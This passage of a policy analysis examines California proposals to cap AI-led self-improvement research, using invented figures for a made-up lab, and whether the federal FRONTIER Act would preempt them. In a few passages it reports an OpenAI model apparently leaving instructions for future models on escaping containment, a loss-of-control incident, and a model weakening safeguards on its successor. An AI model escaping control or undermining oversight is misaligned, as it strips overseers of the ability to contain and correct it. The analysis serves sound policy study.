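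Halden gives an agent a goal, such as cutting the cost of training by a tenth. The agent proposes changes, trains small models to test them, and uses the results to choose the next test. This process comes closest to what Good described. In this case, a cap should count the compute used by the experiments as well as the agent's own, because the agent decides which experiments to run.

Invented figures for one month show how much depends on these choices. Halden uses 8 million chip-hours for research in total.

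| Activity | Chip-hours the older model or agent uses | Chip-hours of training or experiments that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | 100,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Generating training data | 600,000 | The same 3,000,000 |
| Grading outputs | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Running experiments | 100,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,600,000 |

If the cap counts only the middle column, 12.5 percent of Halden's research compute goes to self-improvement. If it also counts everything that follows, the share rises to 82.5 percent. If it adds only the experiments that an agent chose, as suggested here, the share is 30 percent. Under Newsom's definition, the share is zero as long as a person has some input.

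Anthropic's figures show a similar gap in a real company. According to 凤凰网, the company reported in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, but AI-led research used about 12 percent of its research compute. Anthropic would therefore exceed a 20 percent limit based on the share of work led by AI, but would be well under one based on compute.

A rule that depends on who chose an experiment invites rubber-stamping. Halden could have an employee approve 200 of the agent's proposals in four minutes and describe the work as human-led. An evaluator could catch obvious cases by checking how long each approval took and how often the employee rejected or changed a proposal. Subtler cases would be hard to detect, because a good researcher with a good agent might approve nearly everything for honest reasons.

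Companies could also use each other's models. If Halden paid a rival for an agent that wrote its training code, the compute would appear in the rival's records as service to a customer. The law should therefore count the compute toward the company whose model benefits, and require AI suppliers to tell large developers how much compute their service used.

Fist and colleagues suggest a narrower approach. The government would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, set a threshold for each, and act only when a company passed one. The company would then move chips and staff from those activities to safety research or to serving customers. Halden could then let models write as much code as it liked while facing a limit on agents that choose their own experiments. Nobody has yet done the careful analysis needed to set the thresholds. Until someone does, a broad reporting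 duty with a limit on only the last of the four activities would be easier to defend than a pause on all four.

### What slowing would buy

METR's numbers give a rough estimate of how much a pause could slow AI development. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress, measured at its earlier pace, in one year, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra year, a pause that removed all of AI's help would leave 1.2 years of progress. After a year, the company would be 0.8 of those years behind where it would have been, or about five months at its current pace. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 years of progress per year and the same 80 percent, the delay would be less than three months. The delay would be shorter if the pause were narrow, and longer if AI's contribution were about to grow.

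Supporters want to use those months to prepare defenses. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that if automated research makes dangerous abilities improve faster, governments may not recognize new threats from weapons or cyberattacks in time to respond. A software company that needs four months to fix its products after a new model appears cannot keep up if a better one appears every two months. Steven Adler bases his case for Becker's bill on the same point.

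The counterargument is that a pause or cap provides time but doesn't by itself make a company use it to test anything. A lab could spend the months on a larger, human-designed training run. Becker's bill partly addresses this because it would also let Cal OES order a minimum safety share. McNerney's standards might address it too, depending on what they require.

The argument about losing control concerns who does the work as well as how fast it goes. In September, Amodei named AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI as his first concern, and called on the industry to slow down. Fist and colleagues write that if a lab put a model with harmful tendencies in charge of building its successor, it could weaken the safeguards meant to control the new model. They cite reports that an OpenAI model left instructions for future models on how to escape containment, though they note that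 the contents are unclear.

They also think much better automated monitoring might deal with this danger and make a limit on self-improvement unnecessary. That reply would be stronger if companies reliably used the monitoring they have, but OpenAI had a suitable tool in the summer and did not run it on the tests that went wrong. Even so, the worry more directly supports requiring people to choose and check the important experiments than it supports limiting total compute.

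In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies endorsed a version of these arguments in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated research, rather than asking one state to impose a pause. Most of the objections below concern this difference.

### What slowing would cost

**Companies might leave California.** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made this argument against SB 1047 in August 2024, when he wrote to Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever the company had its headquarters. That reply works well for a rule about products, but less well for a limit on internal research, which a company could do in Texas without selling anything to a Californian.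 Much of the industry's computing is already in other states, so moving the restricted work might require little more than transferring a few hundred staff. California could respond by making compliance a condition of selling in the state, and few developers would give up that market, but it is uncertain whether California has the legal power to regulate research elsewhere in this way.

**China might catch up.** Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a proposed six-month pause on AI development in 2023 because he thought it would "simply benefit China". On the estimate above, a year-long pause in California would shorten an American lab's lead by up to about five months at today's pace, which is tolerable if the lead is a year but serious if it is four months. Supporters of pacing answer that the two countries could slow down together. Fist and colleagues want the US government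 to use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, and to tighten controls on chips in the meantime. California can neither negotiate with China nor tighten chip controls, so the risk of China catching up is the best objection to a state moratorium. It is a weaker objection to a cap, because Cal OES could loosen the cap if a foreign rival drew close.

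**People would wait longer for useful discoveries.** Fist and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect economic growth and cures for disease, and five months is a long time for a patient with a fatal illness. But they point out that limiting automated research need not slow innovation overall. If Halden moved a million chip-hours from self-improvement to its customers, hospitals and laboratories could do more with existing models. They also argue that paced research could still improve AI much faster than today, which is true under a generous cap but not under a full pause on everything that now speeds up the work.

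**A moratorium might also slow safety research.** Sutskever and Leike planned OpenAI's Superalignment team on the assumption that people would need AI to do much of the research on controlling stronger AI. The experiment in which Anthropic's models beat two human researchers was on a safety problem, which suggests that the plan could work and that a moratorium would hold back safety research. Lawmakers could exempt that research, but an agent that can run experiments on supervising a model can also run them on making one more capable. Halden could build and improve such an agent under the exemption, then assign it to capabilities research. An exemption would be safer if it covered particular projects for a limited time and if the outside evaluators could see what the agent worked on next.

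## The federal FRONTIER Act and whether California's rules would survive it

The main federal bill on frontier AI, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, would probably preempt, or override, the monthly reports and outside verification in Becker's bill. Its preemption clause does not cover limits on research itself, so the compute cap, the safety share and the wait before internal deployment might survive. But California would then have few ways to check whether companies obeyed them.

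### What H.R. 9925 would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

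| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A public report at each release; incident reports |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

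Halden, the made-up developer from earlier sections, would be "large" if it had spent its $1 billion a year on research for three years. So would a rival whose revenue is too low for most of SB 53's duties to apply, if it had spent $1 billion over the same period. But a lab with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $3 billion, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Anthropic would almost certainly be in the top tier.

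H.R. 9925 would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose content SB 53 leaves to the companies. An outside auditor would check every year whether a company had followed its framework, and would have a right to the records, staff and systems needed for the audit. The company would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. California's audit laws don't include the right of access or the duty to publish.

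The licensed verifier would judge whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $500 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of a disaster that size. The verifier would also have broad immunity if a catastrophe followed. Victims could sue it only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct.

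H.R. 9925 has much stronger incident-reporting rules than SB 53. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if it hurt nobody, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. For OpenAI, that was arguably the day of the June 27 alert, so a report would have been due on June 30, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI could reply that its staff had not understood what they saw, and the bill doesn't define loss of control.

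Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. SB 53 does not multiply penalties by the day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and the verifiers' assessments, and could then sue to enforce the federal rules.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewals would require a new finding. A company that ignored an order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

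H.R. 9925 is not close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor, and no floor vote on H.R. 9925 is known since. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed expires then. Becker's bill can't have a hearing before January 6, by which time H.R. 9925 will probably have expired and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its text is still the best guide to what they would propose.

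### Applying the preemption clause to Becker's bill

Section 9 would prevent states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including facts about a model's training that relate to such risk
- outside auditing or verification of that work, or of compliance with rules meant to reduce catastrophic risk
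- reports to government about safety incidents and similar events

States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

| Duty in Becker's proposals | Area of section 9 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on safety spending or compute | Disclosure | Preempted |
| Independent verification | Outside auditing | Preempted |
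| Minimum safety share | None | Might stand |
| Cap on self-improvement | None | Might stand |
| Wait of a fixed length | None | Might stand |
| Wait that ends only with official approval | Outside auditing, arguably | At risk |

California could argue that a count of chip-hours is an ordinary operating figure, not information about catastrophic risk. That argument is weak because the count is meant to show how much a company does to keep its models under control, and Bonta and Becker have presented the bill that way. A requirement to report only total compute would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't reveal what share goes to safety.

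Section 9 would most clearly preempt verification requirements. It covers outside checks of compliance with any development rule that relates to catastrophic risk, so it would preempt the check even if the rule itself survived. For example, California could limit Halden's self-improvement to 10 percent of its compute, but it could not make Halden hire an evaluator to confirm that it stayed within the limit.

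State inspectors might be able to do the verification instead. The clause covers verification "by a person other than its developer", and courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a government. But the clause also mentions requirements to give outsiders access to models and code, and inspectors would need that access. Without inspectors, the state would depend on whistleblowers and on evidence the attorney general could obtain in an investigation.

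If Cal OES can impose limits only after a finding of danger, losing the monthly reports would create another problem, because they are its obvious source of evidence. Bonta could pass on what he learned from the federal reports if federal confidentiality rules allowed it, but those reports might describe a loss of control in detail without showing how much compute went to self-improvement.

The cap, the safety share and the wait are rules on development, but H.R. 9925 would not preempt them for that reason alone. The bill comes from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A June draft of that act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That draft would probably have blocked all three limits. H.R. 9925 covers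 fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

Companies could still argue against the limits. Section 9 protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers "with respect to model development", which a company could read as a sign that Congress wanted to keep states out of development altogether. But this condition only narrows an exception, and a rule that section 9 never prohibited doesn't need an exception.

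The companies have a better argument, which is that courts sometimes find preemption that Congress did not spell out. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices, and the lawsuit would have removed that choice. Halden could argue that Congress likewise struck a balance by letting the secretary of commerce stop research only for an imminent danger, with a hearing and a time limit, and that a permanent state cap would upset that balance.

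California could answer that Congress had listed the preempted subjects and left out research limits. The bill makes the emergency power exclusive only among federal officials. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* also helps the state because it describes section 9 as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". Halden would reply that emergency orders are one of those functions. California has the stronger textual argument, but it could lose.

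California has won a comparable case. In 1976 it stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), holding that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety but accepting that California's reason was economic. Because Becker's reason is safety, the case would hurt him if a court decided that Congress had reserved the whole subject of frontier AI safety for the federal government, though the short list in section 9 makes that unlikely.

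A waiting period is safest if the bill sets its length in days. If engineers instead had to wait for Cal OES or an evaluator to approve a new model before using it, a company could cite the part of section 9 that mentions "approval as a condition of" development.

### What would happen to SB 53

The sponsors' summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of section 9. The section would probably preempt SB 53's frameworks, release reports and incident rule, while the law's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas. The word "new" might spare obligations that already existed when Congress acted. But section 9 also bars states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones, and the summary supports that reading.

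On incidents and audits, the federal bill would replace a weak California rule with a stronger one. But it could leave a gap, because Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rule that day, and the federal rule might not apply until July 2028. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

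### Other federal proposals and the executive branch

Other proposals were circulating in Washington by the autumn of 2026. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed principles for legislation, and Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. It is unclear how any of these would affect a limit like Becker's cap. A duty of care alone would not conflict with the cap, because a company can take reasonable precautions and also stay under it, but a separate clause overriding state law could block it.

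Supporters of preemption have repeatedly tried to attach it to more popular measures. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In June 2026, the White House offered to support federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and a law against unauthorized digital replicas in exchange for a block on state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Free speech groups objected.

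The executive branch has also acted without Congress. In his December 2025 order, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and he told agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states with such laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state rules.

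The order can't repeal a state law, so its force depends on lawsuits, grant conditions and the powers Congress has already given to agencies. Six months after it was issued, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But Becker's bill would be an obvious target for the task force, and a judge could suspend the law while a lawsuit was pending.

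### Compelled speech

Even if Congress did nothing, companies could challenge the reporting requirements under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. The most helpful precedent for California is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a state require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome.

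The Supreme Court applied that rule narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), ruling against a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. Becerra, now the governor-elect, defended the law as attorney general. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought this probably forced the companies to take positions on controversial questions.

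The number of chip-hours Halden used in March is a fact, but whether 400,000 of them went to "safety" is partly an opinion. Halden could object that the state was making it publicly endorse a disputed definition. It could also argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply, because a compute report isn't an advertisement. A court that agreed would demand a much stronger justification from the state.

A dispute over California's climate laws may indicate which reporting requirements courts will allow. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law that makes companies report their climate-related financial risks, but let the state go ahead with one that makes them report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court didn't explain the difference in its short order, so the case is weak evidence. Still, a compute report looks more like an emissions figure than a discussion of risk.

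Becker could strengthen the state's position by defining categories by observable activities, such as hours spent testing a model for dangerous abilities, so that companies would not have to call anything safe. He could also have companies send the figures to Cal OES confidentially. This would weaken the objection, but employees and the public would not see them.

The cap and the wait regulate how companies use their chips, so they are less vulnerable to this challenge. A company might argue that research is expression, citing *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. California would reply that a cap limits the use of machines, regardless of what ideas the researchers express. That reply should usually succeed, but a rule against publishing a training method would be much harder to defend.

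### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Becker's bill doesn't appear to discriminate, because it would fall mainly on companies based in California.

The more serious objection concerns research in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to strike down a law just because it changes how out-of-state businesses operate. But that law applied to pork sold in California. A cap that applied to Halden's data center in Texas would regulate the research directly, even if no Californian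 ever used the resulting model.

An older California law shows the risk. It required a royalty on the resale of artworks, including sales in other states if the seller lived in California. The Ninth Circuit struck down the out-of-state part in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015). Halden could compare its Texas training runs to those sales. California would answer that Halden's engineers design and direct the runs from San Francisco, and that this gives the state a much stronger connection to the runs than a seller's residence gave it to an art sale elsewhere.

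A rule that companies must comply with the cap to sell in California would be more like the pork law, but it would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

A court would also apply the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone equally is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Companies would point to product delays across the country, while California would point to the harm its residents would suffer if a model escaped control, citing the OpenAI incidents as evidence that this can happen. In *Ross*, three justices doubted that judges can compare economic costs with benefits of a different kind, which helps the state. The reporting requirements should pass this test easily, while a total pause on self-improvement, like McNerney's, would be the hardest to defend.

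### One national rule or state action

The sponsors of H.R. 9925 want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A patchwork would be a modest burden for reports and audits. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and another state allows three, a company can report to both within three. The case for a single rule is much stronger for limits on research. A lab can't train the same model at one speed for Californians and another for everyone else, so California would in effect set the pace for the whole country, though most Americans can't vote for its legislators. Congress could also regulate a data center in Texas without a constitutional fight, and the federal government can negotiate with China.

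The first argument for state action is that Congress has not passed a federal rule. Newsroom America reported that when Newsom released his recommendations in November, he accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Congress can also learn from state laws what works. SB 53's incident rule turned out not to cover the Hugging Face breach, and the federal bill has a better one.

H.R. 9925 would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them, which is a good reason to let states keep some power. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with half of 10^26 operations, the federal duties would not apply to it until Congress changed the law. States could not require the company to disclose the model's risks either, because section 9 covers developers of AI models of every size.

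Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". If H.R. 9925 set only a floor, every developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, and California could still require a report within 24 hours. The state could also keep the outside evaluators it would need to enforce a cap.
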